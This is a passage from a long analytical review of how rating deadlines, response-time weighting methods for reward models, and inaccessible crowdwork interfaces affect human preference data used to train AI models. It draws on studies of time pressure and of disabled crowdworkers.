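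The example is extreme because every slow reader in it prefers B. If slow readers were divided like everyone else, losing them would reduce the number of votes without changing the split. The example doesn't establish how much real groups differ. But a deadline also selects for strong preferences, even among people who read at the same speed. With 100 seconds to decide and a threshold of 1.5, about 49% of raters with no preference would finish, compared with 66% of those with a preference strength of 0.8 and 96% of those with a strength of 2. An employer who discards expired tasks will therefore get a disproportionate share of votes from people with strong preferences.

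Real raters can also see the clock. A rater with ten seconds left may settle for less evidence than they wanted at the start, so a deadline probably lowers thresholds as well as cutting people off. The simple model leaves this out because it holds the threshold b constant throughout a decision.

### Average preference and vote counting

In the two-group example, everyone felt equally strongly, so the majority and the average preference both favoured B. They can differ when some raters feel more strongly than others. Suppose 30% of raters strongly prefer A (v = 2), 70% mildly prefer B (v = −0.5), and everyone has a threshold of 1. The average preference is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25, which favours A, but A gets only 48% of the votes.

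When raters disagree, a reward model fitted with Bradley–Terry ranks responses by something close to a Borda count, even with unlimited data. A Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option credit for each alternative a voter places below it. Echenique and colleagues instead want the average preference, which is utilitarian because it weighs how much each person cares. Their case rests on Kenneth Arrow's proof that no voting rule based only on rankings can meet a short list of basic requirements for efficiency and fairness, and on later work showing that the difficulty eases if preference strengths are comparable between people.

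Careful voting makes this problem worse. When thresholds are high, mild and strong preferences both produce nearly unanimous votes, so the votes carry little information about strength. An option's share of the votes rises almost in proportion to the strength of the preference for it when thresholds are low. If everyone in the last example hurried, with a threshold of 0.5, A would get 53% of the votes and win, in line with the average preference.

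A worst-case result by Gölz and colleagues, which Echenique and colleagues quote, shows the same pattern. It compares the average preference for the best response with that for the response a method picks from votes alone. The ratio can reach at least 1.08 when the threshold b is 0.5, and at least 1.66 when b is 1.5. Carefully collected votes are therefore not automatically a good measure of what people want on average. This is hardly an argument for tight timers, though, since low thresholds also require many more votes and real hurry may do more than add noise.

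The average may not be the right target, since a company might reasonably prefer a response that most people like to one that a minority loves. Averaging v across raters also gives more weight to people who read the material easily, whether or not they care more about the outcome. This happens because the model assumes the same amount of noise for everyone, so a rater who finds the text hard to follow, and whose evidence is therefore noisier, appears to have a weaker preference.

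### Estimating strength from response times

The formula for average time suggests how to recover the missing information. Strong preferences produce fast decisions, and this continues to hold after the votes have become nearly unanimous. With a threshold of 1, raising v from 3 to 4 moves the share of votes for A only from 99.8% to almost 100%, but it cuts the average decision time by a quarter. Rearranging the formula gives:

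v = b × (P(choose A) − P(choose B)) / average time

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a training method on this equation. Most pairs of responses get only one vote, so nobody can observe the average time for a pair. The researchers first train a model to predict that average and make a rough estimate of the rewards. They then train the final reward model with a penalty that corrects for the gap between actual and predicted time, so that small mistakes in the predicted times almost cancel out. For simple linear rewards, they prove that the ordinary method's error grows exponentially as preferences get stronger, while their method's error grows much more slowly.

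They also tested the method on a public collection of about 500,000 images generated from text prompts, where it beat the ordinary method. In that test, the researchers used an existing scoring model as the ground truth and simulated both choices and response times with the drift-diffusion model, rather than collecting them from people. The test shows that the method works when people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but gives little evidence about whether they do.

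The method also assumes that all raters share one set of preferences, so it would not help the hurried majority. Dividing the lead in votes by an average time changes the size of the lead but not its sign, so A would still be ahead in the two-group example.

Echenique and colleagues allow preferences to differ between raters. They give each vote a weight that depends on how long it took, count votes for A as positive and votes for B as negative, and take the average. With a threshold of 1 and time in minutes, a vote for A counts as 3.0 after 15 seconds, 1.0 after 30 seconds, 0.16 after one minute and 0.004 after two minutes. A single weighted vote is a poor guide to what its rater thinks, because raters sometimes make fast mistakes. But the researchers prove that these weights give the correct average for any mixture of preferences, and that no other smooth set of weights does.

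The weights depend on the threshold, which the researchers estimate from the fastest responses. Even a rater with a strong preference needs some time to reach a high threshold, so a shortage of very fast responses indicates that the threshold is high. The researchers average exp(−λt) over all response times t, with λ large enough that slow responses contribute almost nothing. The negative logarithm of that average, divided by √(2λ), approaches the threshold, b, as λ and the amount of data grow. Convergence is slow, so they combine the results for λ and 4λ to remove the largest part of the error.

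With this estimate, the method recovers the average preference given enough data, even if every rater is anonymous and votes only once. Votes alone cannot do this when the threshold is unknown. In simulations, the error of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit leveled off as the researchers added data, while the error of their method kept shrinking.

The researchers also tested their method on real people, using 13,793 choices that 98 participants made in an earlier experiment. Each choice was between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated how much people cared about the amount and the delay, then compared the estimates with the average of separate fits for each participant. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of preferences point in exactly the same direction. The ordinary method levelled off at 0.993 to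 0.994, about 6.5 degrees off target, while theirs reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices, about 3.6 degrees off.

The improvement is real but small, and the task involved weighing two numbers, with no text to read. The researchers also calculated the target by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, which gives preference multiplied by threshold. Participants with high thresholds therefore count for more in the target itself, so the test is poorly suited to showing what happens when thresholds differ.

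### When raters have different thresholds

The proof requires everyone to have the same threshold, which isn't the case when some raters are more hurried than others. In an appendix, Echenique and colleagues find that the estimated threshold then settles at the lowest one in the population, because the fastest responses come mostly from people with the lowest thresholds. They write that such differences are "not harmless", though the estimate remains roughly right if all thresholds are close together.

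In the two-group example, the estimate would settle at 0.5, the threshold of B's hurried supporters. Their votes would average −0.8, as they should. But the votes of A's careful supporters would look very slow for someone with a threshold of 0.5, and slow votes get tiny weights, so they would average about +0.01 instead of +0.8. B would now correctly win, but by three times the true margin.

If the group sizes were swapped, so that 60% of raters preferred A and answered carefully while 40% preferred B and answered in a hurry, the method would still choose B. It is meant to correct ordinary vote counting, which gives hurried raters too little weight, but when its main assumption fails, it gives careful raters almost no weight.

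One suggested remedy is to group raters by something observable, such as task type or annotation interface, and estimate a separate threshold for each group. This should work if an employer knows which raters had a tight time limit. It would not separate two raters on the same project when only one of them fears losing the job over slow work, or distinguish a rater's fresh morning decisions from their tired afternoon ones.

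Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to predict individual preferences instead of an average. Their model uses a few of a new rater's choices to predict the next one, without retraining. They prove that a simplified model of this kind retains some error even with unlimited examples if it is given only the choices, and that adding response times can remove this error. They also fix one threshold for everyone, so a new rater who decides quickly because of a timer could be mistaken for one with firm opinions.

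### Mistaking slow reading for a weak preference

Every method so far needs the time a rater spends deciding, but a computer records the total time on the task. Someone has to subtract the non-decision time, which varies between raters.

In the earlier example, one rater reads two responses in 80 seconds and another hears them through a screen reader in 150. Suppose they have the same preference and threshold, and both decide 20 seconds after they finish. If the software subtracts 80 seconds from every recorded time, it will assign the first rater a decision time of 20 seconds and the second one of 90. With the weights given earlier, for a threshold of 1, the first vote counts as 2.0 and the second as about 0.02. The screen-reader user's vote counts about a hundredth as much only because the audio took longer to play.

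Subtracting 150 seconds from everyone's time would be no better. The first rater's decision time would then be negative, and the method of Echenique and colleagues discards votes whose remaining time is below a small cut-off. The method probably wouldn't subtract that much, since it also uses the fastest responses to estimate non-decision time, and its estimate would tend to settle near the quicker reader's non-decision time.

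This is an inference from the formulas, not a finding about screen-reader users. The reading times are invented, and a practised listener might be much faster. People also weigh responses while they read or listen, so reading and deciding are less separate than in the model. But the same arithmetic applies to anyone who reads more slowly for reasons unrelated to preference, including raters who have dyslexia or work in a second language.

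Echenique and colleagues recognize part of the problem. They show that their basic threshold estimate grows without limit as data accumulate if it ignores even a constant delay. They correct it for a delay that is the same for everyone and leave varying delays to future work. For long AI responses, which take more effort to compare, they suggest adding a term for this difficulty to the preference model. The term could account for the average effect of length, but it describes the pair of responses, so it would not distinguish a slow listener from a fast reader of the same pair.

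Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant in tasks with images, but that in language tasks it may depend on the text. They prove that a small error in the assumed time has very little effect on the rewards their method learns, but an extra 70 seconds for some raters and none for others is not a small error.

*ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, comes closest to a solution. It groups each rater's comparisons by text length and ranks them by response time within each group, assuming that a faster choice reflects a stronger preference. The reward model then learns to give the faster comparison a larger score difference. Because the method uses only the order of each rater's own times, someone who always takes twice as long as others isn't penalized. In simulations with raters of different speeds, it matched the ordinary method with 61% to 83%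 of the data.

Using response times worked less well with real raters. The researchers trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of AI responses, with four judgments for each pair, and tested them on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 52.6%. Adding response times lowered the score to 47.2%, about the same as the 47.7% from ranking the comparisons at random. On held-out MultiPref data, the model with response times did slightly better than the ordinary one, but so did the model with random rankings.

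The researchers suggest that the recorded times were the problem. They included the time MultiPref's raters spent saying how strong their preference was, judging the responses on several separate qualities and writing justifications. A rater with a firm opinion may have spent longer explaining it. The result therefore shows only that total time on a complicated form is uninformative, and decision times could still be useful for language tasks. Most commercial rating tasks are probably more like this form than a single click.

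Kaufmann and colleagues got a better score, 55.6%, when they ranked comparisons by how far the four raters agreed. This method needs several votes per pair, whereas response times take almost no extra effort to collect, but it does not penalise slow readers. Hurry can still distort the results, since low thresholds make people disagree more often, and a pair that most people would judge alike with enough time may look like a close call.

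An employer who still wants to use response times could at least start timing when a screen reader reaches the end of the second response, or when a sighted rater has scrolled to the bottom. The software could also record which interface the rater used, so that analysts can estimate thresholds and delays separately for each. None of these researchers discuss the privacy problem this would create. A record that someone uses a screen reader reveals a probable disability, and one attraction of the anonymous method was that it required no information about the rater.

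## What people judge by when they are hurried

Hurry can make votes more random or bias them toward one kind of response. Suppose that 70 out of 100 raters would choose response A if they read both responses, but a short timer makes half of the raters stop reading. If those 50 guess, A gets 35 votes from the careful raters and about 25 from the guessers, and still wins. If the 50 all pick the longer response instead, and that is B, A gets only the 35 votes and loses. Collecting more votes would make B's win look more certain without correcting the bias toward length.

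Real raters would not all follow the same cue, but in this example A loses if more than 70% of the raters who stopped reading pick B.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon coined the word satisficing for choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A rater who satisfices might stop reading once one response seems acceptable, or judge by something visible at a glance. Satisficing may therefore change the kind of evidence a rater uses, whereas a lower decision threshold only makes the rater stop sooner.

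*Exploring Shopper's Browsing Behavior and Attention Level with an EEG Biosensor Cap* summarises work by Payne and colleagues suggesting that people under moderate time pressure speed up and become slightly more selective about what they look at, and that under heavy pressure they skim.

A rater who skims two AI responses can still see how long they are, how they are formatted and which side of the screen they are on. Of these cues, length is the most likely to matter. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies showing that longer responses often receive higher scores. But a longer response may also contain more useful detail, so a vote for it doesn't prove that the rater skimmed. The effects of length and reading time are also hard to separate. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), a study of how the length of AI answers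 affects people's ability to find errors, did not vary length independently of reading time, and recommends that future studies limit or record the time.

Hurried raters may judge by confident tone because they can notice it in seconds, while checking whether the confidence is justified may take minutes. This is an inference, since none of the experiments described below varied tone.

There is some evidence that people can use a label as a substitute for close reading. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people judging literary style took significantly longer when no label told them who had written the text. They may have read more closely without a label, or they may have spent the extra time trying to guess the author.

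Consumer research offers clearer examples of irrelevant cues. *The Art of Influencing Consumer Choices*, a review of decision neuroscience, reports that people were 6 to 11% more likely to choose an item they had seen for 900 milliseconds than one they had seen for 300. It also describes evidence that the colour and brightness of packaging can lead hurried shoppers to pick the product they like least. But such cues can affect people who aren't hurried. In *Perceptual salience influences food choices independently of health and taste preferences* (Dai, Cone and Moher, 2020), making some foods stand out visually strongly affected choices in every condition, with or without time pressure. Longer time limits may therefore reduce a cue's influence without removing it.

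### How raters read without a deadline

The most detailed evidence on how raters read comes from *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 300 native English speakers online and gave each one ten pairs of AI responses, so three people judged each of 1,000 pairs. A prompt and its two responses together averaged 356 words. The text stayed blurred until the participant moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers record what each person read, in what order and for how long. The method slows people down and would shut out anyone who can't control a mouse precisely.

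Participants often decided before they had finished reading. They skipped an average of about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose, mostly near the end. They reread something in 54% of trials, most often the response they went on to choose. Of those who reread anything, 74% looked at their chosen response last, as if to confirm the choice.

De Langis and colleagues suspect that people recognise the worse response early and see no need to finish it. That would be sensible, and close to satisficing. But people would leave the same record if they lost interest in a response and rejected it without seeing its best part. In one example, a user asks for flavourings to mix into beef patties. One response suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other digresses into the uses of mayonnaise, including as a weapon. The participant lingered over the weapon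 remark and then chose that response, but we can't tell from the record whether the remark was the reason for the vote.

Some reading habits went with agreement between participants:

| Reading behaviour | Relation to agreement |
|---|---|
| Rereading a section | More common among people who agreed |
| Going back and forth between the two responses | More common among people who disagreed |
| Time per word | 315 milliseconds among people who agreed, 338 among people who disagreed |
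| Share of words read | No significant difference (58% and 57%) |

Skimming did not predict disagreement, but this is only mildly reassuring, because people who all skip the endings can agree on a response with a serious mistake in its last paragraph. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later part of each response. They removed the 1.9% of trials in which people had read less than a tenth of the words, so the study covers little of the most careless work. They also did not vary the time allowed, so slow reading and disagreement may both have come from difficult pairs.

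Chang and colleagues used webcams and mouse movements to track 59 crowdworkers who put their own questions to AI models. A 90-second minimum on each topic discouraged haste, but the workers still paid most attention to the early part of a response, and some barely read the response at all. When two responses appeared side by side, workers focused on the opening words of the right-hand one and on a slightly later part of the left-hand one. They also read the left-hand response faster.

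De Langis and colleagues tested whether raters preferred the response on one side and found no preference. Position might matter more if time runs out before a rater has finished reading the second response, but neither study tested that.

There is also evidence that surface cues do not decide most votes. Reward models given only the question and the responses predicted the workers' preferences about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised their accuracy to 64%. If most workers had chosen the longer response, a model given the text should have done much better. Chang and colleagues also told the AI models at random to answer in bullet points, and adding information about when they had done so did not improve the predictions. The test used only 695 comparisons, though, and different workers may have followed different cues.

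### Experiments that change the time allowed

Most experiments that assign time limits at random concern money or morals, and the results vary a great deal.

The task in one set of experiments resembles that of a rater applying written guidelines. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations* (2023), Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues asked people whether someone had broken a rule. In some cases the person had violated the rule's wording but not its purpose, and in others the reverse. For example, a pupil who texts from a smartwatch obeys the wording of a ban on phones in class but defeats its purpose. In an experiment with 359 people, some had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait at least 15 seconds. The table gives the share who said the rule had been broken.

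| What the person did | Answer within 4 seconds | Answer after 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Broke both the wording and the purpose | 94% | 96% |
| Broke only the wording | 52% | 67% |
| Broke only the purpose | 43% | 26% |
| Broke neither | 7% | 6% |

Hurried people gave less weight to the wording. Random error alone explains this poorly, even though both middle rows moved toward 50%. If hurry had lowered everyone's decision threshold enough to turn 67% into 52%, the same formula would have turned the top row's 96% into about 59%, but that figure hardly changed. A repeat study with 1,204 people also found that hurry shifted weight from wording to purpose. When the purpose was easy to guess, hurried participants tended to judge breaches of the purpose more harshly than breaches of the wording, while those who had waited did the opposite.

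A hurried rater might likewise follow the purpose of the rating guidelines and neglect their exact wording. This could even improve the ratings if the guidelines are badly worded. But the people who waited also saw the case again and had to explain their answers, so the extra time may not account for the whole effect.

Hurry also changed how people divided money. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, Persson and Tinghög (2023) asked 1,501 people to make each choice either within seven seconds or after at least seven seconds. One choice was between 10 for each person and 11 for the chooser with 19 for a stranger. The equal split was chosen by 62% of the hurried group and 52% of the delayed group. Guessing cannot explain the difference, because it would have moved the hurried group's figure toward 50%. Hurried people might instead have needed less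 evidence before choosing, which could produce the difference if those who favoured equality felt more strongly than the others. Persson and Tinghög accept that a model of accumulating evidence could fit their results.

When the unequal option gave the chooser 12 and the stranger 4, fewer hurried participants chose the equal split (70%, against 77% of the delayed group), so hurry did not make people more egalitarian in general. The hurried participants seem mainly to have disliked getting less than someone else. Their choices were also a little more erratic, with 18% showing an inconsistent pattern against 13% of the delayed group, so hurry may have both changed what people preferred and made their choices less consistent. On questions such as whether to allow the sale of kidneys, the time limit made no significant difference overall.

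Time pressure does not reliably shift moral judgments in general in one direction. *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* outlines an influential theory that hurried people fall back on rules against harming others, while people with more time weigh the consequences. Researchers often test this with trolley dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) reports experiments with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, which found that time pressure had no effect on these judgments or on how much people gave to charity. In a much smaller experiment with 119 Japanese students, *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* (Hashimoto, Maeda and Matsumura, 2022) found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Support for the sacrifice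 was 52.9% among hurried students and 43.7% among those with time to think.

Some earlier experiments found that hurry made people less willing to sacrifice one person. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* offers a simple alternative explanation, that people under time pressure may tend to say "no". This tendency could also affect rating tasks with yes-or-no questions. An employer could check for it by asking some raters whether a response is harmful and others whether it is safe.

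Time pressure also has mixed effects on other decisions. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which time pressure made people less likely to punish a partner for uncooperative behaviour. *Tempus fugit* reports that time pressure made people more cautious in financial gambles involving losses but had no effect in those involving gains. Other experiments have found more risk-taking with losses.

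### The people who miss the deadline

An experiment on time pressure can mislead if researchers discard the people who were too slow. One example is a 2012 finding by Rand, Greene and Nowak that people are more generous when hurried. Each participant received $4 and decided how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenters doubled and divided among four players. Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in 21 laboratories with 3,596 people, who had to either decide within ten seconds or wait at least that long before deciding.

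When the researchers included everyone, the hurried group contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the delayed group, practically no difference. But 65.9% of the hurried group had missed the deadline. When the researchers excluded everyone who broke the time rules, as the original study had done, the hurried group appeared to contribute 10.37 points more.

Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 60% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 40%, whatever the time limit. The hurried and unhurried groups will then both give 50% on average. If the researchers discard the slow half of the hurried group, its average rises to 60%, and hurry seems to have made people more generous even though it didn't change what anyone gave.

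It is easy to make the same mistake with ratings. An employer who compares votes under a three-minute and a ten-minute timer, but loses the tasks that expired, will partly be comparing different people. Persson and Tinghög avoided most of this problem by letting latecomers answer after a reminder, and an employer could do the same during a trial.

The replication may still understate how a time limit affects raters, because participants could read the instructions for as long as they liked before the ten seconds began. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* criticises this design. In its own experiment, the time limit covered both the instructions and the decision, and time pressure made people less cooperative. Raters usually have to read within the time limit too, so it may change what they know about the options as well as how they weigh them.

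*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) tested people working with an AI model, a task somewhat closer to rating responses. Participants who had enough time were better at evaluating relevance, trustworthiness and stance. The reported statistics imply that there were about 390 participants and that time accounted for roughly 6% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained. But the experiment scored participants' answers rather than asking which of two responses they preferred, and a lower score could reflect random mistakes or reliance on a misleading cue. The case that hurried people rely more on surface cues when comparing responses still rests mainly on studies of shopping, money and rule-following.

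### Whether slower judgments are truer

Speed and effort don't always go together, as Keren and Schul argued in work that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes. A process can be fast and deliberate, or slow and automatic. Psychologists often call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, effortful thinking System 2, which can mislead people into treating a slow answer as a person's real opinion and a fast one as a distortion.

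A quick judgment may come from knowledge. The data worker who knew that ginkgo was no treatment for tardive dyskinesia could have rejected that advice at once, while another rater searched for the answer. Some people simply work fast. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people each rated 60 pairs of 450-word stories. The fastest took a median of 108 seconds per pair, which means reading about 500 words a minute even with no time left for the ratings. The slowest took a median of 418 seconds. Leaving out the fastest person changed the results about as much as leaving out some of the much slower ones. This gives no reason to single out the fast ratings, though it doesn't prove they were good.

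Some fast answers are close to guesses. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), people chose which of two texts a human had written. The fastest quarter, who took less than 10.6 seconds, split almost evenly, while slower judges leaned toward one kind of text. The researcher did not assign how long each person took, so the slower judges may have differed from the faster ones in other ways.

Raters can also use extra time to defend a first impression. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of moral judgment, which Tinghög and colleagues discuss, people usually reach a verdict by intuition and find reasons for it afterward. If that is right, a rater who has to justify a vote may use a longer time limit to write a better justification for the same vote. More time may not correct outside influence either. Among participants with enough time in the 2026 critical-thinking experiment, those who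 could consult an AI model throughout scored 34.0% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44.3% for those without access.

It is also unclear when a judgment is finished. In the Japanese experiment, support for sacrificing one person fell again, to 37.0%, after a group discussion. The answers given after discussion might reflect better arguments or a wish to agree with the group.

An employer can measure how much a cue such as length sways raters without deciding which judgments are more accurate. It could take pairs of responses and pad a randomly chosen response in each pair with sentences that add nothing. Raters would then judge the pairs under randomly assigned short and long time limits. Across many pairs, they should choose the padded response no more than half the time if length itself doesn't sway them. If they choose it 53% of the time with ten minutes and 61% with three, the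 shorter limit has increased the effect of length by eight percentage points. The employer could run the same test with bullet points or a more confident tone.

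## Who is left out by inaccessible tasks and quality filters

An experiment with padded responses, like any other test of raters' votes, covers only the people whose votes reach the final dataset. Some people can't open an account, use the form or finish within the time limit. Others submit ratings that a quality filter then removes.

Most of the research on inaccessible tasks is about crowdworkers who did surveys and transcription on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace whose end In These Times wrote about in 2026. That research now describes the past, and few of those workers compared AI responses. The research on quality filters is newer and covers ratings of AI, but contains little about disability.

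### From sign-up to submission

Suppose two people who are good at judging AI responses apply to compare them. The first is blind and uses a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud and lets the user move through it with the keyboard. The second has limited hand movement and also relies on the keyboard, because clicking a small button with a mouse is slow and painful.

At sign-up, the blind applicant may meet a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps out automated programs, often by asking visitors to recognise something in an image. *Accessible Crowdwork?* (Zyskowski, Morris and colleagues, 2015) found inaccessible CAPTCHAs among the barriers on crowdwork platforms. A requirement like Revature's for continuous keyboard and mouse use could put the second applicant off before they reach the CAPTCHA.

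Employers on these platforms can restrict tasks to workers who have passed a test or built up a good record, and inaccessible tasks can damage a worker's record. If a blind worker accepts a task, discovers that the instructions are an image and returns it unfinished, the platform may count it as abandoned. Zyskowski and colleagues concluded that the design of crowdwork could harm disabled workers' reputations. They also found that workers couldn't filter tasks by the abilities required and had to open each one to find out whether they could do it.

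The best evidence on the tasks themselves is an audit by Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017), in *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*. They searched Mechanical Turk for the word "survey", saved the first page of 100 surveys that needed no special qualification, and ran an automated checker on the saved pages. The checker compared each page with Level A, the lowest of three levels in the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), which the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes. Two of the 100 surveys passed. These were some of the faults:

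| Fault | Surveys with the fault (of 100) | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Software can't identify a control or read its value | 95 | A screen reader can't tell the user what the control does |
| The code doesn't link a form field to its written label | 93 | A screen reader can't match the label to the field |
| The form has no submit button | 56 | Pressing Enter may not send the form |
| The code doesn't state the page's language | 34 | A screen reader may use the wrong pronunciation |
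| An image has no text description | 3 | A blind user doesn't know what the image shows |

On a preference comparison, the first two faults could be serious. A sighted rater sees "Response A" next to one button and "Response B" next to another. If the code doesn't link the words to the buttons, a screen reader may announce only "radio button" each time. The blind rater then has to infer from the page order which button is which, and a wrong guess records a vote for the wrong response instead of leaving the vote missing. Linked labels also help the second rater, who can then click the words as well as the button and so has a larger target.

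The audit probably overstates how many surveys were unusable, since a survey failed if it had even one fault, and some faults are only a nuisance. It may also have missed barriers on later pages. But Swaminathan and colleagues found similar problems when they checked 12 transcription tasks by hand. Only one task labelled its form fields properly, and five couldn't be completed with a keyboard alone.

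A deaf person can't transcribe audio, whatever the employer does. But one audio task gave all its instructions in an image with no description, so a blind worker who could have done the transcription couldn't learn what the employer wanted. In another, the playback and submit buttons were images without descriptions.

A time limit can be a problem even for raters who can operate the form. Blind people may need longer to understand a page's layout and operate its controls, and people with physical disabilities may need longer to react and type, according to W3C's *Understanding SC 2.2.1 Timing Adjustable (Level A)*. Suppose a rating form has 12 controls, and each takes two seconds to reach and set with a mouse but ten seconds with a keyboard. Operating the form then takes 24 seconds with a mouse and two minutes with a keyboard. Under a three-minute limit, the keyboard user has one minute left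 to read the responses and choose between them.

If a form doesn't respond to the Enter key, either rater may have to look for another way to submit a finished answer. A rater who submits on time may still appear idle if the employer measures productivity by mouse movement, as Salomons's did. Someone who never touches a mouse would presumably score very badly, however hard they worked.

### The web standard on time limits

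The WCAG rule on time limits, criterion 2.2.1, is also part of Level A. If a page sets a time limit, the user must be able to do at least one of the following:

- turn the limit off before meeting it
- adjust the limit before meeting it, up to at least ten times the default
- extend the limit at least ten times, after a warning that leaves at least 20 seconds to respond with a simple action, such as pressing the space bar

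W3C considers the first option the most helpful and the last the least. A platform with a three-minute timer could comply by letting raters choose any limit up to 30 minutes, or by offering ten extensions, which would give 33 minutes in total if each added three minutes. W3C based the factor of ten and the 20 seconds for responding to the warning partly on clinical experience, and accepts that some people will still be too slow.

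The rule doesn't apply to time limits longer than 20 hours, or to real-time events, such as auctions, that leave no alternative to the limit. It also doesn't apply if the limit is essential and extending it would invalidate the activity.

A rating company might claim the last exception, but its case is weak compared with W3C's example of a ticket seller that holds seats for two minutes before returning them to the general pool. A rating platform also returns expired tasks to a pool, but nobody else needs that particular task in the next two minutes, and the company can give the same pair of responses to several people at once. A company that wants first impressions has a better claim, because the time limit is then part of what it is measuring.

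Even if a time limit is essential, a site can let users do other work before it starts. In W3C's example, a ticket seller lets buyers enter their names and payment details before the two minutes begin. A rating platform could let people read the guidelines, open the form and find its controls before starting the clock. W3C also suggests that a third party can control the limit when letting users control it would invalidate the result, for example by granting double time on a test. A project manager could do this for a rater, though exam researchers have had to test whether extra time changes what a result means.

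Criterion 2.2.1 covers only time limits that the page itself sets. An average estimated time, a flat price per task and a speed check after submission can also penalise slow work, so a platform could comply with the criterion and still drive out its slowest raters.

The 2017 audit reported no breaches of the timing rule, but this is not very reassuring because its checker read saved copies of surveys. Mechanical Turk attached a time limit to each task, and the checker couldn't observe what happened when that limit ran out.

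### What disabled crowdworkers reported

Zyskowski and colleagues describe their 2015 work as the first formal study of crowdworkers with disabilities. They interviewed 17 people, who were either disabled crowdworkers or job coaches for disabled people, and surveyed 631 adults with disabilities, of whom about 78 (12.4%) had done crowdwork. According to a published summary of the study, 28.1% of disabled crowdworkers had found it difficult to complete tasks in the previous three months, and 18.8% reported declining to take part because of challenges related to their disability. Inflexible time limits were one of the barriers.

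In *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk*, Uzor, Jacques and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,000 workers to find out who had disabilities and of what kinds, then used a more focused survey and interviews to learn how people coped. They found that completion times and task presentation often did not account for disabled workers' needs, which made some workers anxious and occasionally depressed.

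Neither study shows how much the same problems affect everyone. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities*, asked workers with and without disabilities the same questions. They collected 1,200 responses from US workers on Mechanical Turk in October 2020 and kept 1,097, including 181 from people who reported a disability.

The disabled workers reported more difficulty finishing tasks in the time allowed, by 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.79). If answers followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen disabled worker would report more difficulty than a randomly chosen non-disabled one about 67% of the time. On this question, 40% of the disabled workers chose one of the two highest points on the five-point scale. They also reported more difficulty finding tasks they could do (0.52 standard deviations)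 and more often needed another person's help to complete one (0.71).

Yet Rechkemmer and Yin found no reliable difference between the groups in how much of the allotted time people used on tasks they completed. The most likely explanation is that this comparison excludes the tasks that took too long, because nobody completed them. An employer who looked only at completion times could wrongly conclude that disabled workers had no trouble with the timer.

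The 2022 study recruited through Mechanical Turk, so it too missed anyone who had failed at sign-up or given up. It also defined disability broadly. Of its 181 participants, 83 reported depression, bad nerves or anxiety and 58 reported problems with their arms or hands, but only 25 reported difficulty seeing while wearing glasses or contact lenses. The study's averages may therefore differ a great deal from the experience of someone who uses a screen reader.

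People can also struggle to find suitable work for reasons unrelated to the controls on a page. Hara and Bigham (2017), in *Introducing People with ASD to Crowd Work*, spent six weeks with three autistic men who also had intellectual disabilities. One could find tasks on Mechanical Turk alone, but the other two needed a researcher's guidance. All three could transcribe text from images. A prototype tool that chose the next task and divided it into small steps made this easier. Three people are far too few to generalise from, but a rating platform that expects workers to search through long lists of projects might lose people who could do the rating.

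### Why some disabled people choose this work

Some people would have no paid work without rating platforms, even awkward ones. Rechkemmer and Yin cite US figures for 2019, when 30.9% of disabled people aged 16 to 64 had a job, compared with 74.6% of other people that age. Crowdwork removes the commute, which Zyskowski and colleagues' interviewees repeatedly named as a major obstacle to employment. Workers could also choose their hours, work at their own pace between deadlines and keep their disability private.

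The 2022 comparison suggests that disabled workers got more from the job than money. They were more likely than other workers to say that contact with people motivated them to continue, and less likely to name pay. In a follow-up survey, some described a new sense of purpose and more confidence in their abilities.

But 68% of the disabled workers treated their Mechanical Turk earnings as full-time income, although they most commonly estimated those earnings at between $50 and $200 a week. Workers who depend this heavily on the income may put up with inaccessible tasks that people with other options would refuse. This dependence also makes it hard to interpret their overall satisfaction, which was only slightly lower than that of other workers.

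Flexible hours don't suit everyone. Two of the three men in Hara and Bigham's study said they liked routine jobs with fixed schedules, and they were less interested in being able to work at any time than in learning new skills or doing something enjoyable.

AI training work in 2025 and 2026 offers some of the same attractions, since much of it is remote. The recent accounts also describe familiar barriers, including Revature's list of physical requirements, Mercor's on-camera interview and Salomons's mouse monitoring. None of the three accounts measures how many disabled people these barriers keep out. The Mechanical Turk figures can't supply that number, because the platforms, tasks and workers have changed.

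### The case for quality filters

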